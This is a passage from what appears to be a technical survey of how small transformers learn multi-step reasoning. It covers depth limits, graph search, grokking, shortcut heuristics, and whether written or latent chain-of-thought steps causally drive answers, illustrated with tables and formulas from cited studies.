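Doubling and tripling require combining two steps into one before knowing where the first one starts. In logic problems this is easy when each rule has one condition, since "A → B" and "B → C" combine into "A → C" whatever the facts are. With several conditions per rule, the combined rule collects the conditions of both, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. The alternative is to derive new facts one round at a time, which takes as many layers as the proof has steps.

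Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods in one network. They used a probe to track the answer at the query through the layers of an eight-layer network trained on rules with one to three conditions. When all rules had one condition, the answer became readable by about layer $\log_2 \delta$, where $\delta$ is the depth of the problem (layer 3 for a depth of 6). When all rules had three conditions, it became readable only once the number of layers matched the depth. The probe shows when the answer is present, not how the network computed it, but the delay is what one would expect from the two methods.

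Accuracy depends on the number of conditions in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to problems of depth 6, the deepest in training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Layers | One condition per rule | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 |
| 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 |
| 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 |

Four layers are too few for six separate rounds. The four-layer network is not far above guessing with three conditions per rule, but it is right 92% of the time with one. Two layers shouldn't be enough for six steps even with doubling, so part of the two-layer network's 85% accuracy probably comes from cues in the problems. These results are for problems from the sampler used in training, and the eight-layer network did much worse on label-priority problems.

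In theory, six rounds of deduction require about six layers, but direct answers matched chain of thought only in the much deeper networks mentioned earlier. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how many layers training needs, and suggest that the network mixes the two methods. Extra layers also didn't remove the limit set by the training data. On problems with depths from 7 to 12, chain of thought still did better than direct answers at every network size.

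### Search with a fresh pass for each move

If a search doesn't fit in one forward pass, a network can write down its moves and use a new pass for each. Depth-first search, a standard way to organise this, follows one branch to its end, goes back to the last fork and tries the next branch. Each pass then only has to find an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, the vertex to return to.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, ask how many layers a transformer needs to choose a single move in a search. They define a layer's size as its number of heads times the length of its vectors times the number of bits per entry. On dense graphs with $N$ vertices, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least as fast as $N^2$, while a size proportional to $N \log N is enough with two layers. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge. In the second, one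 head favours neighbours of the current vertex and cancels those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived, so the network goes back only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

More layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. For $k \ge 3$, Ma and Sojoudi construct a $k$-layer network that checks whether the goal lies within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

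steps. This gives 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six, far below the 64 of ideal doubling, because the construction spends three layers on other tasks. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a short search. If the goal is farther away than the network can see, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search and may enter a long dead end.

They also prove that training can produce the two-layer search if the first layer is fixed in advance and all training examples are relabelled versions of one small graph in which the search visits several dead ends and returns from each. Under these conditions, the network learns a rule that works on every graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, it eventually chose valid moves in every one of more than 64,000 test situations from random graphs. The proof does not cover the look-ahead versions, and nobody has yet shown that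 training can produce them.

The result is more encouraging than that of Saparov and colleagues, who trained whole networks on depth-first search. Three layers were enough to learn it at every graph size they tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not make it easier. Splitting a search into single moves removes the depth limit, but training is still difficult on larger graphs.

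### Scores at each depth

When a test contains problems of many depths, its average score mixes those the network can solve by its algorithm with those on which it guesses. If a share $p_d$ of the problems has depth $d$, and the network's algorithm can reach the answer in a share $s_d$ of these, the average is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_d p_d \left[\, s_d\, a_d + (1 - s_d)\, g_d \,\right],$$

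where $a_d$ is its accuracy on problems within reach and $g_d$ its success rate when guessing. The test's designer chooses $p_d$, so the same network can get almost any score between its best and its worst. Equal numbers of three-, four- and five-step problems would give the three-layer network of Tian and colleagues an average of 57%. A test with only three-step problems would give it nearly 100%.

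Reporting accuracy separately for each depth avoids this, as long as depth means the number of steps a problem requires. The number of facts in the prompt is a poor substitute, and so is path length when short dead ends reveal which branch is correct. Each score also needs to be reported with the guessing rate, since 60% is much closer to chance on a yes-or-no question than on a choice among 12 values.

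A sharp fall in accuracy at the number of steps an algorithm predicts is good evidence that the network uses that algorithm. For example, the two-layer network's accuracy fell from 100% on one step to 8.4% on two. A gradual decline, like the one on the shuffled arithmetic chains, is harder to interpret.

Accuracy by depth alone can hide the effect of the order of the facts. The three-layer network gets 90% of four-step problems right when the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth, and 20% right otherwise. In a random order, the third fact comes after both one time in three, so the network should get about 43% of all four-step problems right, close to the 46.1% in the main results. Without the split by order, the network would seem unreliable on four-step problems in general, although it is quite reliable when the order of the facts allows it to take all four steps.

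## When in training does a shortcut give way to an algorithm?

A network that ends up with an algorithm may have used a shortcut for much of its training. Wu and colleagues' network, which finds the value of a variable in a short program, began to change about a third of the way through training. A network that combines stored facts took roughly 50 times as long to change as it did to fit the training data. Neither change was complete, since the first network kept part of its shortcut and the second learned to combine only facts that it had been trained to use in the right role.

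### Three phases in one network

Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b=8" or "q=b", and a last line naming the variable whose value the network must find. That variable is one to four steps from its number. The remaining lines are distractors, and some of them branch off from the chain that leads to the number. Wu and colleagues made many of the distractor chains long, because in simpler programs a network could do well just by picking the longest chain.

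They trained a 12-layer network on 450,000 programs and tested it throughout.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no reliable way to choose one |
| 1,200–14,000 | Jumps to 56% | Mostly gives the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

In the second phase, the network was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It also did better on long chains, which tend to start near the top, than on short ones. A network that follows chains link by link should, if anything, do worse on long chains, so this pattern suggests a shortcut even without evidence from inside the network.

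Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases at similar times. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data. This made little difference, so the final accuracy doesn't come from memorising them.

### Following the number along the chain

To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original one. When a program has the lines "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q" and asks for z, the patch first has an effect at the 8. In later layers, the effect moves to the "b" in "q=b", then to the "q" in "z=q", then to the z in the question, and finally to the colon, where the network answers.

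Patching single attention heads shows which ones move the number. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 make the first move, and three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 make the second and third. Three heads in layer 11 then move the number to the output. The head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third moves, which suggests that the network reuses one operation instead of learning a separate one for each link.

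Wu and colleagues also tested the names and values separately. They found 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the number in a line and 26 that predict its variable name. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. Linear probes for the value of every variable at once got at most 31% of the assigned values right. But these probes read only one position, at the end of each line, and the patching results show that the network spreads the values over many positions.

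The account is less complete for four-step chains, where the signal from the changed number disappears after the second variable. This may be because the network joins the later links to each other before the number reaches them, much as path-finding networks merge pieces of a path. A patch that changes only the number would not detect this.

The network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top. The first move happens in layer 6 of 12, which leaves too few layers for 13 steps at one per layer, so this result would also fit merging. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because if these programs also had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three lines for other numbers, and guessing among so few would often work.

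### The heuristic that stayed

When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, an early layer copies the number straight to the colon instead of passing it along the chain. Patches at the colon after this early copy succeeded over 80% of the time from the second phase to the end of training. The rule for line 2 mattered only early in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general mechanism on top of the line-1 rule and overrides that rule when it would give the wrong answer. How the override works is unclear.

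The leftover rule helps the network score above 99.9% on the usual test, but it can cause errors when the length of the program changes. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at all lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, the cases the network had learned first, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A claim that this network does multi-step reasoning therefore has to exclude many of the programs whose answer is on line 1, even though the network gets nearly all of them right at the length used in training.

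### Combining facts stored in the weights

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about facts that the network learned in training and must recall from its weights, whereas a program contains everything needed to answer its question. For example, the network learns that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To answer the question "Barack, wife, born in", it must combine the two facts. The intermediate result, Michelle, is called the bridge entity.

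Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 single facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. They built the two-step training questions from only 95% of these facts, which can be called the practised facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appear in training only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly. Up to that point, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Training on the same data for around 50 times as long raised this accuracy to nearly 100%. This delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

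Wang and colleagues examined the network at several points during training with the logit lens, which treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were the final one and checks which token it would predict. Michelle was readable in layer 5, at the position of "wife", throughout training. But replacing this vector early in training hardly ever changed the answer, and its influence grew only during the long second stretch. So the lower layers could already do the first step early on, and the network learned to use the result later.

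### Why memorising comes first and loses

Two circuits can fit the same training data. The memorising circuit stores the answer to every two-step question separately. The generalising circuit stores the facts in the lower layers for the first step, and stores them again in the upper layers for the second. If there are $A$ practised facts and $\phi$ two-step training questions per fact, the number of items each has to store is

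$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)A, \qquad N_{\text{gen}} \le 2A.$$

With 38,000 practised facts and $\phi = 7.2$, memorising requires storing 311,600 items and generalising at most 76,000. The network can memorise quickly because each answer is a separate association. But weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights during training, favours the generalising circuit because it needs to store less.

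As the explanation predicts, the speed of generalization depends on the ratio $\phi$. At $\phi = 18$, the network correctly answered 96.7% of new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay left to call grokking. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the speed, which counts against the older view that grokking depends on the amount of data. Stronger weight decay also made generalization faster. The item count is only a proxy for a circuit's efficiency, which nobody measured here, but it correctly predicts the direction of each effect.

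### Why comparison succeeded

The same type of network did generalise to isolated facts when it had to compare two of them, though again only after long training. Each of 1,000 entities had a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and the network had to determine which of two entities had the higher value for a given attribute or whether the values were equal.

The difference lies in which layers must look up each fact. To compare two ages, the network can look up both at the same time in the lower layers, each at its own entity's position, leaving only the comparison to the upper layers. It therefore needs only one stored copy of each fact, which it learns from training on the single facts.

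In composition, the second lookup can't start until the first has finished, so it happens in the upper layers, which need their own copy of the second fact. Training favors making that copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some training question, and isolated facts never do.

If this is right, the network should be able to use an isolated fact as the first step but not as the second. Ye and colleagues, who worked with similar invented facts, found exactly that. They also removed certain practised facts from training questions, but only where they served as the second step. The network then failed whenever it needed one of those facts as the second step, and did as well as before on everything else. This test is stricter than the original because the removed facts were not rare or unfamiliar, only absent from the second step during training.

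Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first facts illusory. The causal mask makes the vector at "wife" the same whether or not "born in" follows, so learning the single fact also shapes the vector that the two-step question uses. The isolated facts therefore benefit by accident. But the working definition depends on whether the network uses the intermediate result, not on how it learned to produce it, and their own experiments suggest that the network does use it. They moved the vector for a bridge entity into a different question and counted a success only if the network then answered that question's second step for the new entity. This worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. It almost never worked in the memorising phase, although 92.1% of the bridge entities from practised facts could already be read with the logit lens.

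### A missing fact or a mismatched format?

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different reason for the second-step failure. When a network learns the single fact "Michelle, born in, 1964", its lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to take a vector for Michelle and look something up with it. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues show that a simple linear map can almost reproduce what the upper layers do with single facts, but that the same kind of map fits much worse on two-step questions.

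They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as pairs of internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on questions whose second fact was isolated. This result supports their account, but it fits Wang and colleagues' account equally well, because the extra training also stores the missing facts in the upper layers.

Reusing the lower layers' weights in the upper layers helps to separate the two ideas, because any fact stored for the first step is then also available for the second. Wang and colleagues had found that this sharing makes isolated facts usable, though slowly. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it works for each combination.

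| First fact | Second fact | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails | 84% |

Sharing also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. The cosine similarity between the vector for Michelle in the middle of the network and the vector for Michelle near the input was about 0 without sharing and 0.81 with it, where 1 means the same direction.

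He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, added 2,000 new facts to networks with shared layers that had already learned to combine old ones. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost at once, but not as the second step, even though they had found the correct bridge entity. Shared layers should have supplied any copy missing from the upper layers, so a missing copy was probably not the only obstacle. It seems that the second step needs both access to the stored fact and a bridge entity in a form that retrieves it. For new facts, this took either another long stretch of training or many more examples.

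### A fix that creates a shortcut

The usual training data doesn't require a network to treat Michelle as an output and Michelle as an input as the same thing. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to fix this by adding examples in which the input and the correct output are both "Michelle". With this identity bridge, networks could answer two-step questions without having been trained on any.

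However, Lin and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly don't take two steps. They analysed a much simpler model in which each input token adds a fixed score to every possible answer, regardless of the other tokens. These invented scores show how it can answer "Barack, wife, born in":

| Token | Michelle | Other people | 1964 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wife | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
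| born in | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The model outputs 1964 because "Barack" has a small direct association with that year, and "born in" rules out people. It never looks up Michelle's birth year. The association is a side effect of training. The model has to learn to make both "Michelle" (from the identity bridge) and "1964" (from the single fact) more likely after "Michelle", and to make "Michelle" more likely after "Barack". Training tends towards solutions that reuse patterns, so the model applies Michelle's whole pattern to Barack, including 1964. Without the identity bridge, there is no such pattern to reuse. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a large enough set of facts with one relation per step, the simple model answers every two-step question correctly with the identity bridge and none without it.

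The shortcut becomes less reliable when the data include more first relations, which gives a way to test for it. If the data also include Barack's mother and sister, Barack becomes associated with three birth years. The score for "wife" is the same whoever the question is about, so adding it can't reliably pick out the right year. As the number of first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in the simple model, a standard GPT-2 and three networks with more modern designs. This similarity is good but indirect evidence that the full transformers use the same shortcut. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay kept accuracy higher. They also moved the internal vector for "Barack, wife" closer to the one for "Michelle", as a real two-step method would require.

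The task is also easier than the one on which Wang and colleagues' network failed. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, points out that the identity-bridge training data include every possible second-step fact in that role. The success therefore doesn't show that a network can apply a fact in one role after using it only in another.

### Heads that specialise

Studies of single attention heads show more precisely when a method appears. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, each number gives how many places to step back, and the steps continue until they reach a letter. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the next pair to visit. Both tasks need up to four steps.

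The researchers scored how positional or symbolic each attention head of a 12-layer network was during training. Positional heads choose where to read by position, while symbolic heads choose by the symbol itself. In both tasks, one with numbers and one with letters, accuracy peaked only once the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task needs both types, and the network learned one-step problems first and then longer ones in turn, as more positional heads appeared. The letter task needs only symbolic heads, and the network learned all four problem lengths almost together because they all depend on a last-layer head that forms late. The timing suggests that these heads matter for accuracy, but this evidence comes from observing the heads, not from disabling them.

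A sudden jump in accuracy can therefore mean that a network has dropped a shortcut, or that the last part of a circuit has formed.

The two methods also differ in how well they carry over to longer inputs. When Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant symbols, the letter network stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, which is 53 times the training length. The number network barely coped with any extra length. For a hand-built positional head, they prove that the gap between the best and second-best attention scores is at most

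$$\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

on inputs of length $n$. That is 0.08 for 16 symbols and 0.002 for 100, so the head can hardly tell the right place from its neighbours. The number network isn't relying on a misleading correlation, since its task really is about places. It has a correct method that becomes less precise with length.

### When an early shortcut blocks later learning

A shortcut can also affect what a network learns next. Redman and colleagues trained networks on three tasks in a row. In each task, a chain of clauses in shuffled order determines the values of several variables. The tasks differ only in the symbols used for the operations. They compared BERT with ALBERT, a version of BERT in which all layers share weights.

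Both networks learned the first task perfectly for chains of four clauses, the length used in training. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT was at chance, while ALBERT did much better. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster than the first. BERT sped up less, and one of its four runs never learned the later tasks.

In small versions with one head per layer, ALBERT's attention went mostly from each clause to the one before it, as expected if it updates the value clause by clause. In BERT's later layers, all positions attended to a single token in the first clause. Redman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, but they ran no causal tests. Both networks forgot the earlier tasks almost completely, and mixing in 1% of the old examples largely prevented this.

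BERT and ALBERT differ in design, so comparing them can't show that the shortcut caused the harm. A later experiment by Redman and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained each small network on gradually larger combinations of tasks, ending with the full combination. ALBERT did about as well this way as when trained on the full combination throughout, but BERT did worse. The two BERT networks had the same design and final task, so early learning seems to have hindered the one trained gradually, though the experiment doesn't separate the shortcut's effect from the other effects of early training.

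### Equal scores from different circuits

A network can grok without finding the generalising circuit. He and colleagues added training questions that used isolated facts as the second step, but none that used them as the first. Accuracy on unseen questions still rose late in training, as it usually does in grokking, but the network did not reach its correct answers through a readable bridge entity in the middle layers. When the researchers taught this network new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with old ones, even when the new fact came first.

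Another run included added questions with isolated facts in both roles. This network reached the right answers through the bridge entity within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million for the network that had to grok. It also handled new facts just as well. So the circuit can form without a long delay, and a network can also grok without forming it.

He and colleagues identified the circuit with the logit lens and did not intervene on it. The missing signal alone would be weak evidence, because a bridge entity could be present in a form that the lens can't detect. The failure on new facts makes their interpretation more convincing. All of their networks had shared layers, and the same dissociation might not occur in networks without them.

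A finding about a network's method therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, meaning the weights saved at that point in training. Wang and colleagues' network had the same design and the same near-perfect training score at 14,000 steps as it did after 50 times as many, but only the later checkpoint could combine facts in new ways. Patching the early checkpoint would have shown that the network ignored its intermediate result. Further training can change the method again, so the result of an intervention done before fine-tuning may not hold for the fine-tuned network.

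As with problems of mixed depth, an average score at a single checkpoint can hide a failure. In Wang and colleagues' data, only 5% of the facts are isolated. If a test drew its second facts at random from all 40,000, a network that fails on every isolated fact could still score 95%.

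## Do intermediate steps, written or latent, settle the question?

Writing down intermediate results lets a network solve problems that don't fit in one forward pass, but the written steps don't necessarily show how it reached its answer. The answer may not depend on the steps, and it can be right even when they are wrong. As with activations, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes to match.

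### One update per forward pass

Suppose a network tracks the light through the instructions 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means "toggle", and writes down the state after each one. The correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1. To write the third state, the network needs only the third instruction and the second state, which is already the last token in its input. Each forward pass has to do only one update, so a longer problem takes more passes but no more layers.

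The network still has to find the right instruction. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer circuit that does this. In the example, the instructions are at positions 1 to 4, an end marker is at position 5, and the first two states are at positions 6 and 7. A head in layer 1 looks up the marker's position, and the MLP block computes the position of the right instruction, 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. A head in layer 2 fetches that instruction, and the second MLP block combines it with the latest state.

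Two-layer networks trained on sequences of up to 32 inputs developed these attention patterns, which hardly changed with the input's contents. Only the last MLP block should depend on the task. To test this, Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences, then retrained only that block on parity, the problem of the light. The network reached 100% accuracy, which is good evidence that the rest of the circuit works for both tasks.

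### When the network can ignore what it writes

The automata experiments of Liu and colleagues provide some of the earliest evidence that written steps can go unused. They gave the network a scratchpad, a running record of states, with each state placed directly after its input so that the next update needed only the two most recent tokens. But the network could still read all the earlier inputs and count the toggles, as it would without a scratchpad.

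Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which makes each position attend more to nearby tokens. They trained networks on sequences of 40 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 128. With both the scratchpad and the bias, the networks stayed perfectly accurate on parity and on a task with nested brackets. The scratchpad alone did not help on longer sequences. The bias seems to have made the parallel method harder to learn than the step-by-step one. The bias would be less suitable for the format of Cabannes and colleagues, where the instruction the network needs may be many tokens back.

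### Rewarding only the answer

In these experiments, the training data included the correct steps. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the final answer and leave the steps to the network. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study what a network learns this way. The input lists the edges of two separate chains of $n$ vertices each, followed by a start vertex. The network writes vertices until it reaches the end of either chain and receives a reward if that chain contains the start vertex.

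No transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one forward pass for chains of every length, given the same unproved assumption about circuits as for reshuffling five objects. One layer is enough if the network writes down each vertex it reaches. At each step, its head attends to the edge that leaves the current vertex, and the network outputs the vertex that edge leads to.

A very different method earns almost the same reward. Suppose a network steps backward 90% of the time and forward 10% of the time, except at the first vertex, where it can only go forward. On a chain of four vertices, it takes an average of 201 steps to get from the first to the last, instead of three. It still ends up in the right place as long as it almost never jumps to the other chain. The reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a high reward doesn't show that the network goes straight to the end.

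Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to walking straight if a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a few steps of the end. The probability of a forward step rises to at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

and this holds for every start vertex, including those far from the end. The proof also assumes that there are no training problems of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. If all the training problems start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. So training only on hard problems doesn't teach the network to wander. It teaches it almost nothing.

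The reason is that an untrained network often makes long jumps, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $\bar{S}$ the probability of success without any, the overall probability of success is

$$S = (1-h)\,\bar{S} + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

If each step has a 20% chance of being a long jump, a network gets through 51% of three-step walks without one, but only 0.1% of 30-step walks. On the long walks, the reward is close to a coin flip, and slightly improving the network hardly changes it.

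The analysis assumes that the network prefers stepping forward to stepping backward before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't show that training would correct a network that starts without this preference. It also covers only a simplified one-layer transformer, though the researchers found the same pattern after removing most of the simplifications.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of equations with 15 levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, it got 52.9% right after training on that level alone, 96.2% after training on all levels equally, and 91.6% after training on only the ten easiest. In a version where the equations form a single chain, another language model graded 100 correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the chain backward and then calculated forward. This doesn't show whether Qwen's answers depended on the steps it wrote.

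In the one-layer network, the written vertices must be part of the computation, because the next output depends only on the latest vertex and the list of edges. If a researcher replaced the latest vertex with one from the other chain, the network would follow that chain to the wrong end. A deeper network can also carry information without using the written vertices.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found signs of this in much larger networks, with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the networks to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path through a maze. The networks often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the steps more valid. Networks trained on steps copied from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better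 on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So the benefit of writing steps doesn't require the steps to be relevant, though a network trained on correct steps may still use them.

### Right answers with wrong steps, and the reverse

The match between steps and answers can also change during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on facts about invented entities, with and without written steps. The test problems used entities the networks had seen only in single facts, like the isolated facts in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows percentages at the end of training.

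| Task | Correct answers without steps | Correct answers with steps | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest of three values | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Sort three entities by value | 18 | 92 | 99 |
| Combine two facts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 | 93 |

Writing steps made the largest difference when the network had to combine two facts. If it writes the bridge entity, "Michelle", that name becomes part of the input, and the lower layers can look up Michelle's birth year. The upper layers then don't need their own copy of that fact, which would explain why the failure disappears.

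The last task shows that correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. The network usually listed the right candidates for each condition, but it couldn't find the entity that appeared on every list. Writing steps helps only if the network can do all of them, including this last one. With three conditions, 84% of the steps were correct, but only 7% of the answers were.

The reverse pattern appeared partway through training on the first two tasks. Pengmei and colleagues measured the share of outputs with a correct answer but incorrect steps. This share began near zero, grew as the networks learned to answer, and later shrank. It was larger and stayed high for longer on harder problems. They conclude that the networks first found a shortcut to the answer and only later produced steps that agreed with it.

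But a wrong step doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut. Suppose three people are 65, 72 and 68 inches tall, and the network writes 66, 72 and 68. It can compare the numbers it wrote and still name the second person as the tallest. In the sorting task, answers also received partial credit, so a partly correct answer could add to the difference even if every step was right.

Patching the finished networks gave more direct but mixed evidence. When a network combined two facts, its answer clearly depended on particular tokens in sequence, but Pengmei and colleagues found no clear dependence of this kind in the comparison and sorting tasks.

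### Steps that are vectors

In latent chain of thought, a network feeds its own vectors back into itself instead of writing words. This allows more computation than a single forward pass, but nobody can read the steps directly.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines CODI, a method that trains one network in two modes. In one, the network writes out every intermediate result. In the other, it produces six vectors between a start and an end marker and then answers. Training also pushes the network's internal state just before the answer in the second mode to resemble its state at that point in the written mode.

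Their main network had three layers with two heads each. The correct answer to each problem comes from starting with the first number and repeatedly multiplying by the next number and adding 1, modulo 50. For the input 3, 4, 7, the intermediate result is 3×4+1 = 13, and the answer is 13×7+1 = 92, or 42 modulo 50. A linear probe could read the intermediate result from each of the six vectors.

To test whether the network used the intermediate result, Liang and Pan swapped activations between problems with the same last number but different intermediate results. Given activations from the problem 5, 4, 7, where the intermediate result is 21, the network should answer 48 if it uses this result. In a separate test, they let the answer position read only one of the markers and vectors. The table shows the results as percentages.

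| Position | Answers that changed to match the swap | Accuracy when only this position was readable |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Vector 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Vector 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Vector 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Vector 6 | 0 | 28 |

The network clearly uses the intermediate result. But the swap works best at the start marker, before the first vector, so the network has already calculated the 13 by then. The vectors mostly carry it to the answer position. The 7 gets there by a separate, direct route. When the researchers corrupted the 7, patching the vectors never restored the right answer, but patching the answer position after layer 2 always did.

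Vectors 5 and 6 may still be useful despite the low numbers for swaps there. Each vector feeds into the next, so an early swap also affects the later vectors, while a late swap leaves the earlier copies of the 13 intact. When only vector 5 was available, the network still got 47% of the problems right.

On three-step problems, both intermediate results appeared in order in most training runs. On problems with 4 to 31 steps, usually only the last intermediate result was readable, and sometimes the last two were. Giving the network more vectors, up to 20, did not reliably produce a longer sequence of intermediate results.

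The network can skip early steps because multiplication modulo 50 often erases information. For example, 13×10+1 and 18×10+1 both give 31, so after this step it no longer matters whether the previous result was 13 or 18. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge some results this way. The answer therefore often depends mainly on the last few numbers. With a prime modulus, no multiplier merges results, and the latent method mostly fails. The table shows accuracy averaged over problem lengths up to 32 numbers.

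| Modulus | No steps | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 43 (prime) | 5 | 9 | 29 |
| 47 (prime) | 2 | 8 | 91 |
| 48 | 46 | 91 | 100 |
| 50 | 26 | 44 | 100 |

Patching in the early numbers restored some accuracy on longer problems, so the network makes some use of them, even where a probe can't read the early results. But six latent vectors are not evidence of six reasoning steps. A three-layer network trained without latent steps also had readable intermediate results at successive input positions, though a five-layer version did not.

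### Changing a step and following the answer

Researchers can overwrite an intermediate result in written steps as well as in activations. For "a=3, b=a+2, c=b+4, c?", they can change the written "b=5" to "b=6", delete everything after it, and let the network continue. It should answer 10 if it uses the step and 9 if it doesn't, and any other answer suggests that the change merely disrupted it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) scores interventions on written steps this way and repeats each one at a random position as a control. Liang and Pan's swaps are the equivalent for latent steps.

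Deleting the later text matters because the network could otherwise copy a result from it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports on ten problems that two models answered correctly without written reasoning. When the researchers supplied complete reasoning that led to a wrong answer, one model gave the wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven. So a model may follow written reasoning even when it can answer without it. But this test doesn't show that the models worked through the steps, since they may have just copied the result at the end.

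Leaving the other steps in place can also hide the effect of changing one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or rewording a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the information from other steps.

The choice of task matters too. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped Llama 3 8B's intermediate steps between multiple-choice questions. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, but swapping the vectors of COCONUT, another latent method, left it almost unchanged (60.9% before, 61.0% after). They conclude that the vectors are placeholders and don't encode reasoning. However, the questions test general knowledge, and the model may not have needed intermediate results to answer them. Liang and Pan's swaps changed up to 90% of answers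 on a task that does require an intermediate result.

Even if the answer changes to match an edited step, the network may not have computed the original step from the input. A network that guesses b and then correctly adds 4 would pass this test every time. Researchers therefore also need to check that the network's own steps are correct.

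## How can mechanistic evidence mislead?

An intervention can change an answer exactly as an explanation predicts even though the explanation is incomplete or wrong. For example, researchers had a detailed, well-supported account of how small transformers do modular addition, and then found networks that do it differently.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The network has to compute $a+b$ modulo a fixed number $p$. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that arranges the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It represents $a$ as the point

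$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing. With 12 numbers and $k=1$, each number is 30° further round than the last.

The network then adds the two angles, which amounts to rotating one point by the angle of the other. To compute 1+3, it adds 30° and 90° to get 120°, the position of 4. This requires multiplying coordinates, because

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb.$$

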